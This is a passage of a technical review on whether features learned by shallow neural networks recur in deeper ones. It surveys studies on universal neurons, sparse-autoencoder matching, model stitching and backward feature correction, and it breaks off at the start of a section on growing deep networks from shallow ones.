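Two layers can hold the same information without sharing any units. Suppose one layer has a unit x for language (+1 for French, −1 for English) and a unit y for register (+1 for formal, −1 for informal), and the two properties are unrelated across the texts. A second layer has the units x + y and x − y. The second layer is a rotated and rescaled copy of the first, so centred kernel alignment gives the pair a perfect score, and a linear map predicts either layer exactly from the other. But the unit x + y responds to formal French, and its correlation with the language unit is only 0.71.

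To compare individual features, researchers first have to decide which directions in each layer count as features, which isn't necessary when comparing whole layers. They have mostly used either the network's own neurons or directions learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### Neurons that recur across seeds

A neuron is a hidden unit of an MLP block. Unlike the residual stream, these units have preferred axes, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed.

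They ran 100 million tokens through each model. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated with it most strongly. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate well by chance, so they repeated the search after randomly rotating each layer of the other models. The rotation keeps the layer's information but scrambles its individual neurons.

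excess correlation = average best correlation − average best correlation after rotation

A neuron's excess correlation is its average correlation with its best matches minus the same average after rotation, so averages of 0.8 and 0.2 give an excess of 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium passed, or about 1.3 per cent. The share was about the same in Pythia-160m and 4.2 per cent in GPT2-small.

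Most of the universal neurons were easy to interpret. Some fire on a particular letter, after a comma or in medical text, and one lowers the probability of numbers that could be years between 1700 and 2050. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training and found that they appear early, grow in number and mostly stay universal. Setting their outputs to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, but zeroing the outputs of all the other neurons changed them very little. Universal neurons may therefore affect predictions more than their number suggests.

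These results compare models that differ only in seed. Gurnee and colleagues assumed that changing the seed was the smallest possible change, so the similarity that remained would be a rough upper limit on what to expect after larger changes. The shares also show no clear relation to depth. GPT2-small and Pythia-160m both have 12 layers, but their shares differ by a factor of three, while Pythia-160m and the 24-layer GPT2-medium have about the same share.

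### How a sparse autoencoder picks out features

Two models can share many features even if they share few neurons. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and one explanation is that the network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. An SAE tries to recover the separate features from a layer's activations:

1. An encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function. The result is a strength for each entry in a large dictionary. These entries are called latents, and there are usually many more of them than the layer has dimensions.
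2. Nearly all the strengths are zero. Some SAEs achieve this through a penalty during training, while TopK SAEs keep only the k largest strengths.
3. A decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's direction and adds up the results:

reconstruction = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + bias

Here fᵢ is the strength of latent i and dᵢ is its direction. Training makes the reconstruction as close as possible to the original activations.

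Requiring sparsity affects which features an SAE finds. For example, an SAE trained on a two-dimensional layer might have three latents: (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for legal language and (0.6, 0.8) for French legal documents. The activation (1.8, 2.4) equals 1.8 times the first latent plus 2.4 times the second, but it also equals 3 times the third alone, so a sparse SAE will use the third. An SAE without the third latent would reconstruct the same activation perfectly with the other two. A researcher would therefore list different features for the same network depending on which SAE they used.

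### Pairing latents by when they fire

The usual way to match latents is to run the same text through both models and pair latents whose activations rise and fall together. The models must share a tokenizer so that they process the same sequence of tokens. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to eight pairs of models, including Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, which have 6 and 12 layers, and Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have 26 and 42.

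Lan and colleagues paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other that correlated with it most. They then discarded pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces and the like, pairs whose most strongly activating tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several latents shared one partner. This left 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs, typically about 20 per cent.

For these, they asked whether the latents' directions had the same arrangement in both models. They used two measures that ignore rotation:

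- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the strongest dimensions of each set of directions, looks for linear combinations that correlate across the two sets, and averages those correlations.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two latents within each model, then checks whether the two lists of distances have a similar order.

Lan and colleagues compared the latents in layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B with those in layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. The SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 when they paired the latents at random, and the RSA score was 0.195, against 0.0004. The Pythia models matched best in their middle layers, with layers 2 and 3 of the smaller model most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the larger. The smaller model's last layer was most similar to the larger model's later layers. Features thus match by relative depth, roughly as whole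 layers do.

Latents for related concepts often matched well. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, the 24 latents related to emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Latents for countries scored 0.72 between the same layers, but their score between two Gemma models of different generations was not clearly above chance.

These scores cover only the pairs that passed the filters, one of which kept only pairs whose latents respond to some of the same words. The study is good evidence that a minority of latents have counterparts with similar relations to one another. It provides little evidence about the other 80 per cent, which may be missing from the other model, or may have counterparts in a different layer or in a form the SAE did not capture.

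### The middle layers match best, by one measure

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) studied the two Gemma-2 models in more detail in *Semantic Convergence*. When each latent could be matched at most once, SVCCA peaked at 0.73 between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger. Other pairs of middle layers scored 0.64 to 0.71. Early layers scored about 0.35, and the last layer tested in the larger model averaged 0.37. RSA scores were about a third as high but followed the same pattern.

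The raw correlations between paired latents were highest between layer 2 of both models, between layer 6 of both, and between layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 39 of the larger, rather than in the middle layers. So latents in early layers may fire on the same tokens even though their directions are arranged differently. Whether the two models agree most in their middle layers depends on whether agreement is measured by when latents fire or by how their directions are arranged.

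The early matches are also at the same layer number rather than the same relative depth, since layer 6 is 23 per cent of the way through one model and 14 per cent of the way through the other. This would make sense if the first steps of processing text took the same number of layers in both models. However, Son and colleagues sampled only some of the layers, so the best matches could be at layers they didn't sample.

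Correlated latents show that similar features exist in the 2B and 9B models. But the two residual streams have different numbers of dimensions, so any tool that reads or writes directions needs a translation between them. The suggestion that practitioners could build interpretability tools on the 2B model and use them unchanged on the 9B model therefore goes too far.

### Carrying features from a small model to a large one

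In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) translated between the residual streams of a smaller and a larger model. They fitted two affine maps (each a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), one in each direction, and trained them to undo each other as far as possible. For a given layer of the smaller model, they chose the layer of the larger one whose activations had the highest SVCCA score with it.

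In the smaller models, the chosen layer in the deeper model came after the same layer number but before the same relative depth. The stream after three of Pythia-70m's six layers best matched the stream after four of Pythia-160m's 12, where equal relative depth would be six. For GPT-2, the stream after six of 12 layers best matched the stream after ten of 24, where equal relative depth would be 12.

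Chen and colleagues then stitched each pair together at these layers, once with the small model first and once with the large model first. The table gives the resulting next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
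| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues regard these losses as close enough to the originals to support a weak form of universality. The last column matters most for recurrence, and its losses are 8 to 17 per cent higher than those of the small models alone. They would be equal if the larger model held everything that the smaller model's later layers need, in a form that a linear map could extract. In GPT-2, the increase is 0.28, nearly as large as the difference in loss between the two original models. The missing information could still be in another layer of the larger model, and the maps were fitted to reproduce activations rather than to predict text. Without a seed baseline, we also can't tell how much of the increase comes from the difference in size.

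The same maps can transfer an SAE from the small model to the large one. One map translates the large model's activations into the small model's space, the SAE reconstructs them there, and another map translates the reconstruction back. Because the maps are affine, these three steps combine into a single new SAE. Without further training, the new SAE did better than chance but clearly worse than one trained on the large model. One reason is that it can read from and write to only as many dimensions as the small model has, which for the Pythia pair is 512 of the large model's 768.

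Starting from the transferred SAE still made training more efficient. SAEs for Pythia-160m trained this way reached about 90 per cent explained variance with 30 to 50 per cent less computation than those trained from random weights, even counting the computation used to fit the maps. Their latents' directions also moved less during training. This supports the idea that many of the small model's features are useful for describing the larger one, but the larger model's SAE still had to learn the rest of its features.

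Simple classifiers transferred well. On average across eight datasets, a classifier trained on Pythia-70m's activations was about as accurate on translated activations from Pythia-160m as one trained directly on the larger model. Steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour, were less reliable. Chen and colleagues took vectors that make Gemma 2B respond in another language and moved them to the 9B model, where they worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Steering is a causal test, so its successes are stronger evidence than a correlation.

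### One dictionary for several models

Another approach avoids matching by training a single dictionary for all the models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) did this for versions of Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 with about a billion parameters each. The method also works for models with different tokenizers, because it splits the text only where token boundaries coincide in all four models.

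Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as latent 500, is meant to represent the same thing in every model. To encourage this, training makes all the models use the same latents for a given piece of text, and requires each model's latent strengths to reconstruct both its own activations and the other models'. Half of the time, the latents are selected using a single randomly chosen model, so that the SAE also works when only one model is available.

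The shared dictionary explained 80.3 per cent of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate SAEs. When each model selected its own latents, the correlations between models were 1.8 times as high as for separate SAEs whose latents were matched afterwards. Descriptions of what a latent responds to in one model also applied in another, although the training did not directly reward this.

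The high correlations are partly a product of the method, since the training objective rewards similarity between the models. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for these four models. Their result does show that the low match rates found by matching features after training underestimate how much the models have in common. But the four models are similar in size and come from different developers, so the experiment compares model families rather than depths.

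Ognev and colleagues also found that they could freeze the dictionary and attach a new model to it by training only an encoder, a decoder and biases. To test for recurrence, researchers could adapt this method by learning a dictionary from a shallow network, attaching a deeper network to it, and measuring how much of the deeper network's activations the existing latents do not explain.

### Agreement by layer in vision models

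*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of individual features. It examined 162 image models with various architectures, training data and objectives. For each model, it measured the similarity between every two of 22,248 photographs of objects, then broke this table of similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One might give high weights to animals, for example, and another to red things. The paper used these dimensions instead of SAEs, which would have meant matching thousands of latents in every pair of models.

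The dimensions of every two models were paired one to one, and each pair was scored by the squared cosine similarity between the two dimensions' weights. The scores were corrected for chance, so 0 means no more agreement than with shuffled photographs, and 1 means a perfect match. A dimension's universality is its average score across all the other models.

In the penultimate layer, the one just before the output, scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the breakdown on the same model gave a median of 0.84, so the method could have detected much closer matches than even the most universal dimensions showed. People who looked at the highest-weighted photographs found no clear theme in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions and 4 per cent of the most universal ones. Models with more parameters did not have more universal dimensions (r = 0.08).

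Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis at three earlier positions in each network. The last column gives the correlation between a dimension's universality and how often people thought its photographs shared an object or concept.

| Position in the network | Average universality | Correlation with shared concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent of the way through | 0.377 | 0.26 |
| 50 per cent | 0.349 | 0.31 |
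| 90 per cent | 0.243 | 0.48 |
| Penultimate layer | 0.196 | 0.61 |

Early layers agree more across networks than later layers do, but this may not mean that networks learn the same early features and then diverge. Mahner and colleagues caution that they scored each position only against the same position in other models, so the averages refer to different comparison sets. The penultimate layers of untrained networks also agreed with one another at 0.223, slightly more than those of trained networks did, but agreed with trained networks at only 0.047. The photographs and the architectures can therefore produce considerable agreement without any learning. Early layers are closest to the photographs, so some of their higher agreement may have the same cause. Comparing them with the early layers of untrained networks would show how much.

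In this experiment, "depth" means a layer's position within a network, not the network's total number of layers. The results suggest where to look for shared features, but they don't show whether an 18-layer network and a 152-layer network share fewer features than two 18-layer networks do.

### Two SAEs on one model disagree

SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features, so a missing match between two models may not reflect a difference between the models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on activations from an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the latents were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models, two datasets and several types of SAE. TopK SAEs were less consistent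 across seeds than ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features that the model uses. The example with French legal documents shows how two SAEs can find different features without either being wrong. This also affects how to interpret Lan and colleagues' figure of about 20 per cent. A latent with no partner in a deeper model might have had no partner in a second SAE on the same model either, although the two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable because they used different criteria. Failed matches are therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent, while successful matches are more informative, provided they beat a suitable baseline.

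### Features that match only after a rotation

Rotations between models with different seeds are another problem for matching features. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* applied an SAE trained on one Pythia-70m model to eight others that differed only in their seed. In most layers, the reconstruction was worse than predicting the average activation. With one rotation fitted for each pair of models, the SAE explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance.

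That recovery is weak evidence that individual features match, because an SAE can reconstruct activations well by matching only the overall shape of the data. In the paper's smaller model, a two-layer transformer trained on brackets, the SAE explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A stricter test is whether each latent fires on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70m, the rotation raised the average correlation from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, a clear improvement that still leaves much of the difference.

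The paper describes the rotations between models as effectively random. This is hard to reconcile with its report that, before any rotation, latents from separately trained SAEs match in direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 in most layers. In a space of 512 dimensions, even the best match among several thousand random directions would usually have a cosine similarity below 0.2. Perhaps the SAEs started from the same initial directions and stayed close to them, in which case we could learn little about the models from the high similarity.

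The rotation objection rules out comparing raw directions between models, or moving an SAE or steering vector from one to another without a translation. Pairing features by correlated activations is unaffected because each SAE is applied only to its own model, and rotations don't change the results of SVCCA or RSA. Translating between models of different width requires a more general map than a rotation, like those of Chen and colleagues.

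### What changes besides depth

In every comparison above between language models with different numbers of layers, something else changed as well.

| Models | Layers | Width of the stream | Studied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 6 and 12 | 512 and 768 | Lan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 12 and 24 | 768 and 1,024 | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B | 18 and 26 | 2,048 and 2,304 | Lan and colleagues |
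| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 26 and 42 | 2,304 and 3,584 | Lan and colleagues, Son and colleagues |

By size alone, the two generations of Gemma come closest to isolating depth, since the newer model has 44 per cent more layers and is only 12.5 per cent wider. However, they also differ in training and design. The Pythia models share their training data, but one is 50 per cent wider than the other. A wider residual stream has room for more features, so extra width alone could produce new latents or split old ones into more specific versions.

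These studies support the claim that some features of a small language model have recognisable counterparts in a larger, deeper one from the same family. They don't establish what share of features would recur if only depth changed. To estimate that, researchers would need to measure how many latents recur after retraining the SAE on the same model, then after retraining the model with a new seed, and then after changing the number of layers at a fixed width. If 30 per cent recurred in the first comparison, 25 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third, most of the missing matches would not be due to depth.

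Vision researchers may be able to come closer to isolating the effect of depth by using existing networks. The collection that Mahner and colleagues analyzed includes residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers, all trained to classify the same set of images. These networks share the same basic design and widths, and differ mainly in how many times they repeat their blocks.

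## Why does training with more layers change what the early layers learn?

In ordinary training, an early layer learns from an error signal that passes down through every layer above it. Adding layers changes that signal, so the early layer may learn different features even if its own architecture and the training data stay the same. In the one-number network, for example, the first layer learned 0.8 when trained alone but only about 0.34 when trained with a second layer. Theorists have tried to work out when such changes are small enough for a shallow network's features to recur in a deeper one.

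### Fitting a polynomial one layer at a time

The best-known account comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*. They study networks whose activation function squares its input, so each layer can double the degree of the polynomial below it. One of their examples is the target

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

The network starts with the squares x₁², x₂² and x₃². The lower trained layer can combine these into polynomials of degree four, and the upper one can reach degree eight. Ideally, the lower layer would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴. The upper layer would then only have to add x₃², square the result and multiply it by 0.1.

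If we train the lower layer alone, however, it learns the degree-four polynomial closest to the whole target, including the part of degree eight that it can't represent. That polynomial is usually not x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴. It could, for instance, be

(x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴

This multiplies out to x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.63x₁²x₃² + 0.1x₃⁴. The last two terms reduce the error by partly matching the expression in brackets, but they leave the layer with a feature that mixes x₁ and x₃. If we freeze this layer and train another on top, the new layer has to build on this mixed feature.

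When both layers train together, the upper layer gradually takes over fitting the high-degree expression. The error from that expression shrinks, so including x₃ in the lower layer no longer reduces the error, and the lower layer moves back towards x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction. Its counterpart is forward feature learning, where lower layers learn the simpler part of the target and higher layers use it to learn the more complex part.

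The same researchers, Allen-Zhu and Li, had described forward feature learning a year earlier in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019). They considered targets made of a simple function F plus α times a more complex function of F, and showed that a three-layer residual network can learn both parts. Their analysis left an error of about α in the first layer's version of F, a limit that backward correction removes. In a later example, an error of size α in the lower layer still allows the upper layer to learn its own part to within α². Only α² of the target is then left for the lower layer to imitate, so its error also falls to about α². If α = 0.1, the error falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and further rounds reduce it more. In practice, both processes run continuously during joint training rather than in separate rounds.

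A lower layer can also fit its own part of the target perfectly and still have the wrong features. For example,

x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = ⅕(x₁² + 2x₂²)² + ⅕(2x₁² − x₂²)²

Suppose the rest of the target is a small multiple of (x₁⁴ + x₃)² + (x₂⁴ + x₄)². An upper layer can build this as a quadratic function of x₁⁴, x₂⁴, x₃ and x₄, but not as a quadratic function of x₃, x₄ and the two terms on the right. Training a shallow network doesn't favor either pair, since both give the same output. In the theory, the lower layer avoids this problem by having many more neurons than it needs. Their random combinations of x₁² and x₂² contain enough information for the next layer to recover the right pair. A narrow shallow network could therefore learn different features from a deep one even when the deep one has no error to correct.

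### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem of Allen-Zhu and Li says how wrong the lower features can be. Let α_j be the weight of layer j's contribution to the target, and suppose that the layers up to ℓ have been trained to a prediction error of ε. Then, for any layer j up to ℓ, roughly

squared error of layer j's features ≤ (α_{ℓ+1}² + ε²) ÷ α_j²

Features count as correct if they match the target network's features after a rotation. If three layers contribute with weights 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the first layer's features may be wrong by about 0.1 when we train it alone, and by about 0.01 once the second layer has learned its contribution. Once we add the third layer, no layer remains above it and only the prediction error matters.

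The guarantee covers a narrow class of networks with quadratic activations, skip links, and an output that is a weighted sum over all the layers. The target must itself be a network of this form, and the inputs must follow a Gaussian or similar distribution. The number of layers must grow more slowly than log log d, where d is the number of inputs. Even for a million inputs, log log d is less than five. The result also depends on training with a variant of gradient descent that unlocks layers in stages, because other networks could reach the same low error with quite different features.

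Allen-Zhu and Li offer an informal argument and experiments to support the claim that training one layer at a time can't match joint training. Their proven lower bounds apply only to methods that use a fixed set of features and to two-layer networks, so *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) goes too far when it describes their work as a proof of this claim.

### The information gap

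The theorem's most important assumption for recurrence is the information gap, which requires each layer to contribute much less to the target than the layer below it. To see why this matters, suppose the target is x₁ + c·x₃³, the inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the lower layer can represent only linear functions. The best linear approximation to x₃³ is 3x₃, so a lower layer trained alone learns x₁ + 3c·x₃. Once a higher layer represents the cubic term, the correct lower feature is just x₁.

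| Weight c of the complex part | Feature learned alone | Cosine similarity with x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | x₁ + 0.3x₃ | 0.96 |
| 1 | x₁ + 3x₃ | 0.32 |

If the gap is large, the shallow network's feature is slightly wrong but easy to recognise in the deep network. Otherwise, the feature is mostly a substitute for something the shallow network couldn't represent, and joint training replaces it.

In classification, the weight of a layer is approximately the accuracy gained by adding it. Allen-Zhu and Li found a clear gap between these gains on CIFAR-10. A network with two hidden layers classified more than 75 per cent of the images correctly, while going from seven layers to eight added less than one percentage point. They also cite their earlier experiments without a gap, in which deep networks failed to learn the hierarchy at all, even though another network with the same hierarchy generated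 the labels.

Other tasks probably differ in whether they have such a gap. Language modelling seems likely to have one, because word-pair statistics alone give useful predictions. XOR has none, because neither input alone gives any information about the answer. If the theory extends to these tasks, early features should recur more reliably in language models than in networks trained on tasks where a partial solution doesn't improve predictions.

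### Features that change but stay close

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for backward correction in ordinary image classifiers. They trained only the first layer of AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, for 80 epochs (passes through the data), by which time its filters had stopped changing noticeably. They then trained all five layers together for another 120 epochs, and the first layer's filters improved, judging by pictures of them.

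A second experiment measured the effect on accuracy, using a 34-layer residual network and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The researchers trained the lowest layers alone, froze some or all of them, and trained the rest of the network from random weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent for single models.

| Layers trained first | Those layers alone | All of them frozen, rest trained | All but the last eight frozen, rest trained | Every layer trained |
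|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 79.4 | – | 79.7 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 72.7 | – | 79.6 |
| 9 | 67.3 | 69.8 | 79.9 | 79.3 |
| 13 | 72.0 | 72.1 | 78.3 | 79.4 |
| 21 | 76.9 | 76.1 | 77.6 | 79.1 |

When the first 13 layers stayed frozen, training all the layers above them raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training the last eight of those 13 as well recovered most of the lost accuracy. So features good enough for a 13-layer network were a poor basis for a deeper one. But freezing only the first layer barely reduced accuracy. Correction may make AlexNet's first layer look better without affecting accuracy much, or the two architectures may differ.

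The weights of the lower layers changed little when they were trained with every layer instead of alone. The average correlation between the neurons' weights in the two versions was 0.93 to 0.97. Their correlation with the random starting weights was at most 0.13, so the versions were not similar simply because training had barely changed the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that backward correction is local, meaning that it makes small but necessary changes to features that were already nearly right.

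These correlations are weaker evidence for recurrence than they appear. In the runs that trained every layer, a penalty kept the lower weights close to the values learned in the shallow network. Accuracy did not suffer, so the experiment shows that a good deep solution exists near the shallow one, but not that training without the penalty would reach it. A constraint of this kind was necessary to compare weights directly, because two networks with different random starts would usually have their neurons in different orders. Comparing the neurons' activations after training without the penalty would be a better test.

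The correlation of 0.95 is encouraging for researchers who want to find a shallow network's features in a deep one, but the seven points of accuracy lost by freezing 13 layers matter more for reusing those features unchanged. The cubic example shows that a feature with a cosine similarity of 0.96 can still include a sizeable amount of the wrong input.

### Training each layer separately

Layer-wise training, also called greedy training, prevents higher layers from correcting lower ones. Each layer learns through a small temporary classifier attached to its output, and no error signal reaches the layers below. If this correction matters, networks trained this way should benefit less from depth than networks whose layers are trained together.

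In *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, Sakamoto and Sato (2024) found that adding layers improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 more with joint training than with layer-wise training. With joint training, accuracy rose from 91.5 per cent for an 11-layer network to 94.7 per cent for a 50-layer one. With layer-wise training and the same standard loss, it rose only from 89.3 to 90.4 per cent.

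They also fitted a linear classifier to each layer's activations in the 50-layer network. After joint training, accuracy improved gradually from layer to layer. After layer-wise training, it jumped in the early layers and then levelled off. When the researchers kept those early layers and retrained the later ones jointly, accuracy rose only from 89.9 to 90.8 per cent. A network trained jointly from the start reached 94.8 per cent. The early layers had apparently discarded information that the later ones needed.

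This suggests a second reason for early layers to change with depth, besides the imitation of complex terms. The last hidden layer of a shallow classifier has to separate the classes well enough for a linear readout, but the same layer in a deep network doesn't, because later layers can separate them further. It can therefore keep details that later layers can use but a linear classifier can't. The deep network's early layers could then separate the classes less well than the shallow network's do, even though they contain more of the relevant information.

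Training each new layer with temporary layers above it closes much of the accuracy gap between layer-by-layer and joint training. In *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018) trained layers one after another on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With a linear classifier on each new layer, the correct class was among the network's five best guesses for 79.7 per cent of images, slightly above AlexNet's 79.1 per cent. When they put two temporary convolutional layers between the new layer and its classifier, a similar network reached 88.7 per cent. An 11-layer VGG network trained this way reached 88.0 per cent, the same as its jointly trained counterpart.

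Belilovsky and colleagues present this as evidence that layers don't have to learn jointly. Allen-Zhu and Li reply that the temporary layers supply the correction, because each new layer trains together with others above it. Both descriptions fit the results. A layer seems to need information from later layers, but not necessarily from all of them. It is less clear how many are needed. Two extra layers were enough to match VGG-11, but the 34-layer residual network benefited from correction across at least eight. A jointly trained 152-layer network also did considerably better on ImageNet than any of the layer-wise ones.

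Width matters too. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) reports that sufficiently wide networks nearly close the gap between the two training methods in self-supervised learning, which uses unlabeled data. One possible reason is that wide layers don't have to discard as much information. If so, features may recur more between wide networks of different depths than between narrow ones.

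*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* reports that, in language models, the gap with ordinary training grows with the number of separately trained blocks. In one comparison, the validation loss was 3.62 for ordinary training, 3.73 for two separate blocks, and 3.66 for overlapping blocks. Overlapping lets some layers train with those above them, so its benefit agrees with the ImageNet results.

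### Features that only higher layers reveal

Backward correction cleans up features that a lower layer has already found. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling*, argue that joint training can also reveal features that the layer would never find alone. Early in training, the change in a neuron's incoming weights depends on the average of

label × response of the layers above × activity of the layer below

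If the upper layers are untrained and have tiny weights, their response is nearly constant across inputs, so the lower layer learns only features that are directly related to the label. Once the upper layers have learned something, their response varies with the input, and the lower layer can also learn features that are related to the label in combination with that response.

Suppose part of the label is the product of two independent signs, Z and S, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The average of ZS × S is zero, so S appears irrelevant. But if the upper layers respond to Z, the average of ZS × Z × S is 1, and S becomes easy to detect. In the artificial task that Dandi and colleagues constructed, another part of the label reveals Z first. Layer-wise methods learned only the visible features, while joint gradient descent also learned the hidden ones, like S. The theory predicts that the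 hidden features need about d³ examples for d inputs, compared with d^2.5 for the visible ones. Ignoring constants, that is a million examples against 100,000 when d is 100. The prediction depends on assumptions about the strength of the signal from the upper layers.

In this task, the shallow features recur, because joint training keeps the visible ones and adds others. The early layers of the two networks could still look quite different when compared as whole layers. The difference should also depend on the amount of data, since with too few examples the deep network would not find the hidden features either.

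Dandi and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm that builds a network layer by layer, then works back down and adds the directions that the upper layers reveal. They tested it on CIFAR-10 images sorted into animals and vehicles. With 5,000 training images, a convolutional network built this way came within 0.15 points of the accuracy that the purely layer-wise version reached with 50,000. After a few passes, new directions had replaced about half of the original ones.

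This is a much larger change than you would expect from weight correlations above 0.9. At least some of the difference comes from the methods, since this algorithm inserts new directions, whereas the earlier experiment penalised movement away from the old weights. On the largest training sets, the algorithm recovered only about half of the advantage of joint gradient descent, so it doesn't fully describe what joint training does. It is still unsettled how far early layers move when they train freely.

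### When the data supply the intermediate steps

Daniely (2026) proves in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* that residual networks trained one layer at a time can learn very deep hierarchies of concepts if the data contain the right labels. Each training example comes with labels for many concepts. The simplest concepts are easy functions of the input, and the rest are easy functions of simpler concepts. For instance, "curved line" might help to define "wheel", which helps to define "car". The network isn't told which labels belong to which level.

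Each level takes several layers. When the network first predicts a label correctly, the label's score may still be too uncertain for the next level to build on, and further layers make it more certain. But no layer needs correction from later layers, because the simple concepts have their own labels. In the polynomial example, training provides only the final number, so the network has to learn the intermediate quantities without labels for them.

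Daniely conjectures that the internet supplies labels at many levels of difficulty, which may partly explain why large models learn so well from it. Daniely's proof, however, requires every example to carry all its correct labels, which real data rarely do. If the conjecture is right, features with direct support in the data should depend less on network depth. Next-token prediction may provide such support for simple features, since some tokens can be predicted from local patterns while others require much more.

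### Simple patterns first

Deep networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) found that a linear classifier could account for almost all of a deep network's improvement in the first epochs. Even after fitting the training data perfectly, the network retained what it had in common with the linear classifier. *Neural Networks Trained with SGD Learn Distributions of Increasing Complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2023) similarly found that image classifiers first used averages and pairwise correlations in the data, and only later higher-order statistics.

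*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested networks on artificial data that shared only the low-order statistics of the training set. The networks did well on these data early in training but later lost the ability. The paper also found evidence that language models learn low-order statistics first, which is consistent with their early bigram phase. The bigram subnetworks suggest that a network can lose this ability without losing the information behind it.

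Networks without nonlinear activations show how this order can arise. Such a network learns several independent patterns, each with a strength s in the data. In a result that Dandi and colleagues trace to work by Andrew Saxe and colleagues in 2014, the network's estimate m of that strength changes at the rate

D × m^(2 − 2/D) × (s − m)

where D is the number of weight matrices. The formula assumes that all the matrices contribute equally. Growth is slow at first because m is small, and it stops when m reaches s. If m starts at 0.001, the time taken to reach half of the final value is as follows.

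| Weight matrices | Strong pattern (s = 1) | Weak pattern (s = 0.1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 23 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 148 | 9.5 |

Both networks learn the strong pattern first, and the separation is greater in the deeper one. The order depends on strength rather than simplicity, but when there is an information gap, the simple parts of the target are also the strongest. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly expect higher layers to learn complex signals only after the lower layers have learned enough, even when all the layers train from the start.

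A deep network may therefore resemble a shallow one most closely partway through training, before its higher layers have learned enough to change the features below them. Most comparisons of networks of different depths use only finished networks. Comparing a finished shallow network with versions of a deep one saved during training could show whether a feature missing from the finished deep network never formed or formed early and then changed. Researchers who add layers to a trained shallow network start with its features already in place, so they can directly follow how those features change.

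## Can a deep network be grown from a trained shallow one?

If deep networks relearn what shallow ones have already learned, we should be able to skip some of that work by giving a deep network the shallow one's weights. This is the idea behind depth growth, in which researchers train a shallow network, add layers and continue training all the layers together. They do it mainly because each training step takes less computation while the network is shallow.

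### Ways to add layers

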